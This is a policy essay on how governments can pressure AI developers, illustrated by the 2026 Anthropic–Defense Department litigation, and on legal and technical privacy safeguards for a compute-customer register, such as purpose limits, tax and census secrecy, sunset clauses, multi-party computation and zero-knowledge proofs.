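Governments can also influence models by deciding which ones to buy. In July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because a model breaks these rules, the supplier may have to pay for removing the model.

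One of Trump's complaints in the order was that a model had changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. That is a fault in a product that agencies might use for research. But the only ideology he named as an example of bias was diversity, equity and inclusion, and he listed ideas about race and gender that he associated with it. Requiring neutrality but describing bias on only one side makes uneven enforcement more likely. The order does let suppliers comply largely by disclosing their instructions to the model and similar documents, which gives officials less room to judge the model's opinions.

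The government has wide freedom to choose products for its own use, and Trump wrote in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to everyone else. But in 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government may not use funding conditions to control what recipients say outside the program it is paying for. A developer could comply with a purchasing rule by making a special version for the government. If that cost too much, it might change its model for all its customers, and the rule would affect what ordinary users read.

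The order does not mention rented compute, but it supports the third step of the argument, that American officials as well as Chinese ones have written conditions about the opinions AI models express.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, went well beyond a purchasing rule. Military users had used a special version of Claude since March 2025 under Anthropic's terms, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person directing it. In fall 2025, the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses".

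Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the negotiations. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

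On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree and said he would otherwise designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for products that might expose government systems to sabotage. In the same meeting, he raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

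Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling" and announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Hegseth's announcement, read literally, threatened Anthropic's access to compute. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which also sell cloud services to the military, so both companies would have had to choose between the two customers. The formal designation that followed was narrower, excluding Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems. Hegseth had still claimed the power to isolate an AI developer from its suppliers, and he did not need a customer register to do it.

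### Two courts and two laws

The department explained its decision in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to their restrictions. An army has good reason not to depend on a supplier whose permission it might need during a battle. But Michael also complained in the memo about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

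Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March 2026. If the department was worried about its chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. In August she ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government argued that the case concerned a contract, not speech. She rejected this partly because of *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court had refused to treat pressure on business relationships as unrelated to expression. She also found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude that the department was already using.

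The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one, in reviewing a separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law Lin applied requires a risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The Act covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, even if its motives were good.

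The majority also found that Anthropic had lost its place because it refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI safety. The department had tolerated years of public advocacy and kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits. Lin had thought the same negotiations made the claim of a security threat less believable. Michael's memo contains both the contract dispute and the complaint about the press, so it does not settle which was decisive.

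The judges partly disagreed about what Anthropic could do. Lin emphasized that it could not change a model already in use. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the appeals court pointed out that restrictions trained into Claude had already stopped government users from performing tasks, and feared that a defense system might "fail to engage". Both can be true, because a developer that cannot change a model already in use can still train different restrictions into the next one.

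Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that contractors would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a security threat. National Law Review suggests that the ruling could cover a software company that can cut off access when a customer does not pay. By the same reasoning, a cloud company that enforces its own acceptable-use rules might be a supply chain risk.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

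The two restrictions concerned surveillance and weapons, so the dispute is evidence that a government may punish a developer for what its model refuses to do, and perhaps for criticizing the government. It was not about making Claude express an opinion. The appeals court noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion, so losing the government as a customer had not ruined the company. Losing access to chips would probably have done far more damage.

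### Whether code and chatbot answers are speech

American courts have treated computer code as speech since the 1990s, when the Commerce Department required a license to publish encryption software online. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that this licensing system violated the First Amendment. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. A third agreed the following year, in a case about software for copying DVDs, but allowed the government to restrict what code does as long as the restriction did not target what the code expresses.

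The law on chatbots' answers is less settled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbot as speech. Even if a model has no rights, its developer may be expressing views through it, and its users have a right to receive information. A law that penalized model output critical of the president would be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge on either ground.

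Renting chips is not speech in itself, but restricting it could still violate the First Amendment, as a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used did. The state exempted the first $100,000 a year, so only 11 publishers owed the tax in 1974, and one of them paid about two-thirds of it. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1983 because it singled out the press and, within the press, a few large publishers. A compute threshold also falls on a few large companies. The government could answer that the threshold applies to models for weather forecasting and drug discovery as well as chatbots, and courts usually accept general rules that affect speech only incidentally.

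### Names, donors and age checks

An identity check can discourage speech even if nobody examines what the customer says. In 1995 the Supreme Court upheld the right to hand out anonymous leaflets about a local school tax. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state. California said it needed the names to investigate fraud, but it had rarely used them for that and had accidentally published about 1,800 of the confidential forms online. The Court held that the state could not collect so much sensitive information mainly for its own convenience.

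A group of dissidents who rent chips to train a model could make a similar argument against a compute register. The argument would be stronger against a register of every small customer than against one of ten frontier laboratories, because the government would be collecting many names with little connection to the danger.

The Court was more favorable to identity checks in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025. Texas required websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The Court upheld the law by six votes to three. It applied a fairly lenient test because the state may keep such material from children and the burden on adults was only incidental. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that adults have a right to view this material and may not want to identify themselves to do it.

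The government could cite *Paxton* to defend a check on people who rent enough chips to train a dangerous model. But the Texas law it upheld depended on a long-accepted power to keep certain material from children. The government has no similar power to keep political opinions from adults, so *Paxton* would be much less useful for defending an identity check on everyone who wants to use a chatbot.

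### The case for safety conditions

Supporters of licensing can answer that safety rules concern what a model helps people do, not the opinions it expresses. A model that can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent is dangerous whatever political views appear in its output. A government that forbids such help leaves people free to argue about chemical weapons, including in favor of them.

The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). It allowed Congress to ban training and expert advice for foreign terrorist groups, even about peaceful activities, but stressed that anyone could still speak in favor of those groups independently. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case when similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals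 court ruled on the judge's reasoning.

This is a strong answer to the view that every safety condition is censorship, but it depends on how the condition is worded and who applies it. Instructions for making a weapon are still words, and a developer usually keeps a model from giving them by training it to refuse questions. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Lin found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, but a historian or a student with the same questions would have less influence.

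### Two conditions on a license

Suppose a developer needs a government license to rent enough chips for a very large training run. To keep the license, the developer must submit the finished model for tests. One possible condition is that the model must not give a beginner substantial practical help in making a nerve agent. Another is that it must not encourage contempt for national institutions. The table shows how each condition applies to the same answers.

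| What the model writes | Nerve agent condition | National institutions condition |
|---|---|---|
| Working instructions for a nerve agent | Fails | Passes |
| The same instructions, with insults to parliament | Fails | Fails |
| An essay for leaving the chemical weapons treaty | Passes | Depends on the examiner |
| A satire about parliament | Passes | Fails |
| An essay in praise of parliament | Passes | Passes |

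A condition regulates opinion if changing the opinion in an answer, but not its practical usefulness, can change the result. Adding insults to instructions for making a nerve agent makes no difference under the nerve agent condition, but it changes the result under the contempt condition. Officials applying the nerve agent condition can also ask chemists whether the instructions would work. Contempt has no comparable test, so the result depends on what the examiner finds disrespectful.

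American courts would probably strike down the national institutions condition even if officials never enforced it unfairly. In 1988 the Supreme Court rejected an Ohio city's rule that let the mayor decide which newspapers could put vending racks on the sidewalk. The Court feared that such broad discretion would lead publishers to censor themselves to stay in the mayor's favor. A developer that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run would have an even stronger reason to keep its model from criticizing parliament.

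The nerve agent condition becomes harder to defend if officials broaden its wording. If they replaced "substantial practical help" with "information about chemical weapons", a model could fail the condition for explaining how a government gassed its own citizens. A dictator would welcome that change, and the license would still appear to be about safety.

A condition against "election disinformation" would be close to policing political views from the start. A model that gives out the wrong election date can stop people from voting, and officials can check the date without judging anyone's politics. But officials would also have to decide whether it is disinformation to generate text claiming that the last election was stolen, and they may owe their jobs to the winner.

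## Purpose limits, access controls and sunset clauses

Careful wording can keep a safety condition from turning into a test of opinion. Lawmakers have similarly tried to protect records by limiting what officials may use them for, who may open them and how long the power to collect them lasts. They can also design a register to hold less information. The table shows which kinds of expansion each safeguard could block if it worked as intended.

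| Safeguard | New purposes | New recipients | New people | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limit | Yes | If the law lists the recipients | No | No |
| Access controls | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Sunset clause | At the deadline | At the deadline | At the deadline | At the deadline |
| High threshold, regularly reviewed | No | No | Yes | No |
| Records kept by providers | Partly | Yes, for bulk access | No | No |
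| Proof without identity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if nobody can change what it proves |

### Compatible purposes in European law

The best-known purpose limit is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Under Article 5, an organization may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not reuse it in a way that is incompatible with them. It must also collect no more data than it needs for those purposes, and keep the data in identifiable form no longer than necessary.

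Under Article 6(4), an organization deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one has to consider how closely the two are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person, and whether safeguards such as encryption are in place. If a cloud company in Frankfurt checks an engineer's passport because the law requires it to identify large customers, its fraud team could probably use the passport details to investigate a break-in to the engineer's account, but its sales team could not use them to work out which engineers had left a rival firm.

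But the company can skip this test if the person consents, or if a law authorizes the new use and is a necessary and proportionate way to pursue certain public aims, including national security, criminal investigation and taxation. German legislators could therefore open the passport records to tax inspectors without showing that collecting tax is compatible with AI safety. A separate directive covers the police.

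Officials may also ignore a purpose limit. During the Covid pandemic, German law allowed health offices to use restaurants' guest lists only to trace infections. Many restaurants used an app called Luca, which encrypted guests' details so that the restaurant and the health office had to cooperate to read them. In November 2021 a man suffered a fatal fall after leaving a restaurant in Mainz, and the police wanted witnesses. The health office simulated an infection in the system, the restaurant released its data, and the police got the details of 21 guests. Prosecutors later admitted that this had no legal basis and apologized.

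### Census secrecy

American census law is much stricter. The Census Bureau may use what people and businesses tell it only for statistics. It may not publish anything that identifies them, and only its sworn staff may see individual forms. An employee who discloses one can go to prison for up to five years. The law has no exception for the police, and the Justice Department concluded in 2010 that the USA PATRIOT Act had not created one for national security.

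The Federal Trade Commission once demanded the copies a paper manufacturer had kept of forms it sent to the Census Bureau, and in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that this law protected only the bureau's copies. Congress responded the following year by protecting companies' copies too. A compute law would need a similar provision, because an agency that could not get a training report from the Commerce Department might otherwise subpoena the cloud company's copy.

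In March 1942 Congress suspended census secrecy by letting the commerce secretary give census information to any agency for use in the Second World War. The following year the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, as Margo Anderson and William Seltzer discovered in government archives decades later. The suspension ended in 1947.

The Census Bureau did more harm in early 1942, when it gave the Army counts of Japanese Americans in small areas. The counts helped the Army plan the removal of more than 100,000 people from the West Coast, but they did not break the secrecy rule because they identified nobody. Statistics about compute could also reveal what a single customer is doing. If an agency published the number of training runs in each city, the figure for a city with only one laboratory would show how many runs that laboratory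 had done.

Census secrecy barely hinders the government because the Census Bureau never has to act against a named person, but an AI safety office would have to. If the office could use its records only for statistics, it could not contact a developer whose model had started helping people attack hospitals.

### Tax secrecy and 1.28 million addresses

Tax secrecy is therefore a closer model, since the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has to act on the records it holds. Section 6103 of the tax code makes tax returns confidential, then lists who may see them and why. Congress passed it in 1976, after President Nixon's White House tried to use tax records against his opponents. Willful unauthorized disclosure is a felony, and victims can sue for at least $1,000 per disclosure.

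In April 2025 the Trump administration arranged for the IRS to share data with ICE, the agency that carries out deportations. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that ICE then asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people, relying on an exception for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. That exception requires the requesting agency to supply each person's name and address, and it allows the IRS to send information only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation or a related proceeding.

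The IRS used software to compare ICE's list with its own records. For most matches, it checked the name and taxpayer number but not the address. ICE only had to include a number that looked like a zip code, and some of its entries read "Unknown Address". A federal judge later said that ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345" and still received an address, according to Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*.

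The IRS sent back 47,289 addresses, and the government told the court that a single ICE employee had received them. If that employee had spent just ten minutes on each person's case, the work would have taken about four years:

47,289 × 10 minutes ≈ 7,900 hours

The judge stopped further sharing under this procedure in November 2025. According to Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE approximately 42,695 times* (2026), she found the following February that the IRS had broken the law approximately 42,695 times. The IRS had admitted much less, estimating that ICE's addresses were potentially incomplete for under 5 percent of the people whose details the IRS disclosed. The judge counted every match made by taxpayer number, because the IRS had not first checked whether ICE had supplied an address. In a separate case, a Massachusetts judge barred ICE from using the data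 it already had.

On September 8, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the order against the IRS. The court ruled that the procedure "indisputably contravenes" the tax code and warned officials that willful disclosures could bring civil and criminal penalties, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*.

The same court had ruled in February that the agreement itself was probably lawful. Section 6103 protects the contents of a tax return more strictly than the taxpayer's name and address, and the court declined to read the section as forbidding large requests for addresses alone. ICE may therefore be able to get many more addresses if it fills in its requests properly. At a hearing in October, judges on another appeals court suggested that the government's argument could let it target nearly anyone's returns (Manganis, 2026, *1st Circ. Skeptical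 Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*).

In Section 6103, Congress specified what a request must contain and who may receive the answer, which gave the courts specific rules to enforce. But the IRS had sent the addresses months before the first court order. The weaker protection for names and addresses is also a warning for compute, because a customer register consists largely of them.

### A purpose limit for compute records

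A compute law could let a safety office use customer records only to identify who is behind a training run above the threshold, or to respond to a serious AI accident. It would forbid using the records in tax, immigration, trade and ordinary criminal cases. It would fully protect identity details and cover the copies of records that cloud companies keep. It would also have to protect foreigners explicitly, because the Privacy Act, the main US law on personal data in government files, generally covers only citizens and permanent residents.

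A drawback of such a law is that an official who noticed signs of a large fraud in a training report could not tell the police. Lawmakers could make an exception for an immediate danger to someone's life, as they did in the tax code, but a general exception for serious crime would give the police most of the information the limit was meant to keep from them. The limit would also not stop a later government from lowering the threshold or adding questions to the form.

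### Logs and default settings

A purpose limit is hard to enforce if nobody knows who has looked at the records. Agencies can log each search, with the official's name and reason, so auditors can check for misuse.

Logs can help expose misuse of collected data. Auditors used the FBI's logs to find improper searches of messages collected under section 702, which include Americans' conversations with foreign targets. One of these searches covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. More than two dozen advocacy groups cited that search in a letter opposing a quick renewal of the law, which is quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*.

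The FBI then changed its software, which had searched this data by default, so that agents had to choose to include it. According to the intelligence agencies' annual reports, FBI searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 the next year and 5,500 in 2024. One investigation of foreign hackers accounted for about 1.9 million of the 2021 searches, and the counting method also changed, but the fall is still very large after allowing for both.

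A log works only if it records every kind of search. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that more than 99 percent of the bureau's searches followed the rules. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, reports that the surveillance court had faulted the government for unlogged searches. Staff had used filters to pick out Americans' messages from the results of broader searches, and this filtering did not appear in the annual count or reach the auditors. Copies of bank reports create a similar problem, since FinCEN relies on other agencies to log most searches.

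### Hits, names and judges

Tiered access lets an official see a little information first and more only if there is a good reason. European police forces use it when they search one another's DNA databases under the Prüm agreement. A search initially shows only whether a profile matches, and the police must make another request to learn whose it is. A 2024 EU regulation speeds this up by requiring countries to supply basic personal details within 48 hours of a confirmed match.

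An investigator could ask each compute provider whether it had rented more than ten thousand chips to a company on a sanctions list. The provider would answer yes or no, and the investigator would need a court order to see the customer's file. This protects customers who do not match, but an investigator who could ask unlimited questions might still reconstruct much of the register from the answers. The law would therefore have to limit how many questions officials ask and require a reason for each.

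Requiring a court order gives someone outside the agency a say, but legislators can gradually remove that protection. The legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi describes this happening in Sweden in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). A 2012 law let the police approve their own access to past phone records for intelligence work. The government moved that decision to prosecutors in 2019, after the EU's Court of Justice required approval by a court or an independent authority.

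Sweden also weakened the separation between its signals intelligence agency and the police. When the agency gained the power to tap fiber-optic cables in 2008, the government calmed a public backlash by promising to keep this work apart from law enforcement. The police could receive relevant reports but could not direct the collection. In 2013 parts of the police gained the power to direct it, though they could no longer receive intelligence about matters under criminal investigation. The government removed this limit in 2019 because reports about a planned terrorist attack would have to stop just as the police opened an investigation. The police still could not use the intelligence in criminal investigations.

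Naarttijärvi calls such changes "safeguard rollbacks". The stated purpose of the surveillance may stay the same while its protections weaken, so people who watch only for new purposes could miss these rollbacks. Each Swedish change had a practical justification, and the 2019 argument about terrorism was a good one. Such justifications make rollbacks hard to resist once the records exist.

### From "and" to "or" in the cloud rule

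Trump's 2021 order also told the Commerce Department to require methods for limiting all third-party access to customer records, unless that access was "consistent with this order and allowed under applicable law", according to the text on GovInfo.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal turned this into a ban on sharing with third parties except where access is "consistent with this subpart or lawful". The order required access to meet both conditions. Read literally, the proposal requires only one, so it would allow any otherwise lawful sharing, even sharing unrelated to the rule. The bureau did not explain the change, which may be a drafting mistake and would be easy to correct.

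The bureau let providers choose their own methods, such as encryption. It also wrote in its explanation of the rule that these limits should not stop providers from sharing threat information with the US government, but the regulation itself mentions sharing only with other providers and industry groups. A company that wanted to volunteer customer information to officials could cite that explanation.

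Under stronger access controls, officials would need a court order naming the customer, could not copy the whole register, and would have to send a log of every search to an inspector outside the agency. The main drawback is delay. If a model were helping hackers shut down a power grid, officials could not wait two days for a judge. In such an emergency, they could open the customer's file immediately and seek approval within, say, 48 hours, deleting what they had obtained if the judge refused. The inspector would have to count these emergency searches so that officials could not quietly make them routine.

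### Four powers with expiry dates

Purpose limits and access controls rely on officials following them every day. A sunset clause ends the power on a date lawmakers set, unless someone renews it.

| Power | First deadline | Who renews it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 215, business records | End of 2005 | Congress | Renewed several times; lapsed in March 2020 |
| Section 702, foreign communications | End of 2012 | Congress | Renewed several times; lapsed in June 2026 |
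| Chemical-facility security program | 2009 | Congress | Renewed several times; lapsed in July 2023 |
| Cyber emergency | April 2016 | The president | Renewed every year |

Congress renewed section 215 while the NSA's phone records program was still secret, so the early expiration dates did not lead to a proper debate. The June 1, 2015 expiration date was more useful because it came after Edward Snowden's disclosures. Members of Congress who wanted to keep any of section 215 had to accept the end of bulk collection.

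Section 215 lapsed in March 2020 after the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal. The FBI could still use it for investigations that had begun earlier. For other investigations, it returned to a narrower law from before 2001, which covered records from transport companies, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. A sunset clause may therefore narrow a power without ending it.

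Section 702 took on more uses despite its deadlines. EPIC, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026), says that Congress enacted it as a temporary counterterrorism measure and that agencies increasingly use it against drugs and hackers. The 2024 deadline may have helped the law grow. Congress widened the definition of a service provider in the same bill that renewed section 702, so members who disliked the change had to weigh it against losing the whole program.

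In 2026 Congress extended the law for short periods while it argued about whether officials should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages. On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 to renew it until 2029, Banner and Backbone reports. The bill would also have banned the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, an unrelated measure. The Senate declined to take it up by 52 votes to 47. Negotiations then stopped after Trump chose Bill Pulte to run the intelligence director's office temporarily, according to Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*. The law lapsed on June 12.

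The lapse had little immediate effect because the surveillance court's existing approval lets collection continue for another 278 days. Companies that refuse to comply risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026).

Supporters of renewing Section 702 were still looking for a way to do so before the new Congress arrived in January. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted this too. As of November 18, lawmakers had not decided whether to include the renewal in the annual defense bill (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). If they do, most members will have to accept it to fund the military, and there may be no separate vote on warrants.

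### When a useful program expires

Congress authorized the chemical-facility security program in 2006. The program required high-risk plants to protect dangerous chemicals from terrorists and let the government check workers' names against a terrorist watchlist. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it. Senator Rand Paul then blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the program lapsed a few days later.

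CISA, the agency that ran the program, could no longer inspect about 3,200 plants or check new workers' names. The agency said that more than a third of its earlier inspections had found at least one security gap. Two years later, Congress had still not restored the program. The deadline had stopped a program that almost every House member supported, and supporters of compute oversight have good reason to fear the same outcome.

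The proposed cloud rule relies on a national emergency over cyber threats. By law, the emergency ends each year unless the president extends it, but the president also gains powers from it. Presidents have extended it 11 times since 2015, and they have kept an emergency over Iran in force the same way since 1979. Congress can end an emergency early, but it needs two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

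The law creating a compute register could expire after three years unless Congress voted to renew it. Six months earlier, an independent inspector would publish a report on how often officials had used the records, for what purpose and with what result. If the law lapsed, the government would have to delete its copies within 90 days, and no existing order could prolong collection. To avoid an accidental lapse like the chemical program's, Congress could guarantee itself a vote before the deadline that no single senator could block. Congress could later change that guarantee, but it would have to do so openly.

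### A threshold that rises

These safeguards matter only to people whose details are in the register. A high compute threshold keeps most customers out of the register, but only if lawmakers raise the threshold as training runs grow.

A fixed compute threshold can quickly come to cover more models, as the EU's AI Act shows. Under the Act, developers have extra safety duties if they train a model with more than 10^25 operations. When negotiators agreed on this threshold in December 2023, only a few models had reached it. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. The European Commission can change the threshold, but the law does not raise it automatically.

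A compute law could instead set the threshold each year at a quarter of the largest known training run. If the largest run grew from 4 × 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise from 10^26 to 4 × 10^26. The number of registered customers would depend on how many developers were close to the frontier, and a company whose training runs stayed the same size would eventually leave the register.

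A rising threshold works against the aim of catching dangerous models, because developers learn to do more with less computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need an eighth as many in two years. The threshold would then exclude a developer who could build a model that had once seemed dangerous enough to register.

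A government could reasonably choose either approach, depending on whether it is more worried about frontier models or about a particular ability, such as designing a virus. It should decide this in public each year, because a private annual review would just give officials a regular opportunity to include more people.

### Adding up usage without sharing it

If cloud companies keep the records until they receive a lawful request, officials cannot browse them. Congress chose this approach for phone records in 2015. But a customer can defeat this approach by splitting a training run among several companies. For example, a developer could use 4 × 10^25 operations on one cloud, 5 × 10^25 on another and 3 × 10^25 on a third. The total would be above 10^26, but no company would see more than half of it.

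The companies could find the total without showing one another their figures, using a method called secure multi-party computation. Each splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

4 = 9 − 7 + 2

5 = −3 + 6 + 2

3 = 1 + 8 − 6

The first company adds the first piece from each line and gets 7. The second adds the middle pieces and also gets 7, and the third adds the last pieces and gets −2. They announce only these sums, which add up to 12. Real systems use much larger random numbers, and an extra step can hide the total and reveal only whether it is above the threshold. More than 100 employers in Boston have used the method to compare men's and women's pay without revealing their own payrolls.

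This would make a central database of chip-hours unnecessary, but the companies would still have to know that they were dealing with the same customer. If they used a common identity number, other agencies could also use it to link the customer's records. A developer could also split the run among companies that have different owners on paper, so the calculation would find the correct total only if the identity checks had found the real owners.

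### Proving a fact without giving a name

A zero-knowledge proof can go further by letting someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A bank or notary would check a customer's passport and issue a digital credential. The customer could then prove to a cloud company, without giving their name, that an approved organization had checked their identity and that they were not on a sanctions list.

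This is already practical for simple facts. *Anonymous credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and shelat, 2024) showed that a phone can produce this kind of proof from a standard digital identity document in about a second. In the 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked whether companies had privacy-protecting ways to verify identity but did not require any.

Companies should not confuse such proofs with hashing, a common shortcut that scrambles an identity number. A nine-digit passport number has only a billion possible values, so one modern graphics card can hash all of them in about a second and find the match.

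Anonymous customers are mainly a problem after an attack, when investigators want to know who rented the servers. The provider could store an encrypted name that a court and an independent agency have to unlock together. But the Luca contact-tracing app also had two key holders, and in Mainz both did what the police wanted. The system would work better if the key holders had different interests, for example if one represented cloud customers. An anonymous credential also proves little about a company's hidden owners, and its holder might lend it to somebody else.

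### Proofs about training and chips that report

A developer might also prove how it had trained a model without revealing the code or data. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, did this for an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Each training step took about 15 minutes to prove. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a single step for a model with 100 billion parameters would take more than three months:

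15 minutes × 10,000 = 150,000 minutes ≈ 104 days

Large models need many thousands of steps, so this method is nowhere near ready for the training runs that governments care about.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes using the chips themselves. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of part of the model being trained. The developer would keep enough information to show inspectors which training run had produced it. Inspectors would not have to look at every chip. If 1 percent of a data center's chips held snapshots from an unreported run, checking 300 at random would find at least one with a probability of about 95 percent:

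1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The design would still need new methods for proving that a snapshot came from a particular run. Governments would learn less about each training run, but they would have to keep a register of chip owners, because a developer could otherwise train on chips that no inspector knew about.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) review six verification approaches, including chip features, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programs. They consider the approaches promising but warn that some of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attacks. They also call for protections against abuse.

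Customers have their own reasons to distrust such chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips could reveal their location or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had any such feature. A customer who accepts a chip that proves one harmless fact must also trust whoever controls its software, because an update might make the chip report something else.
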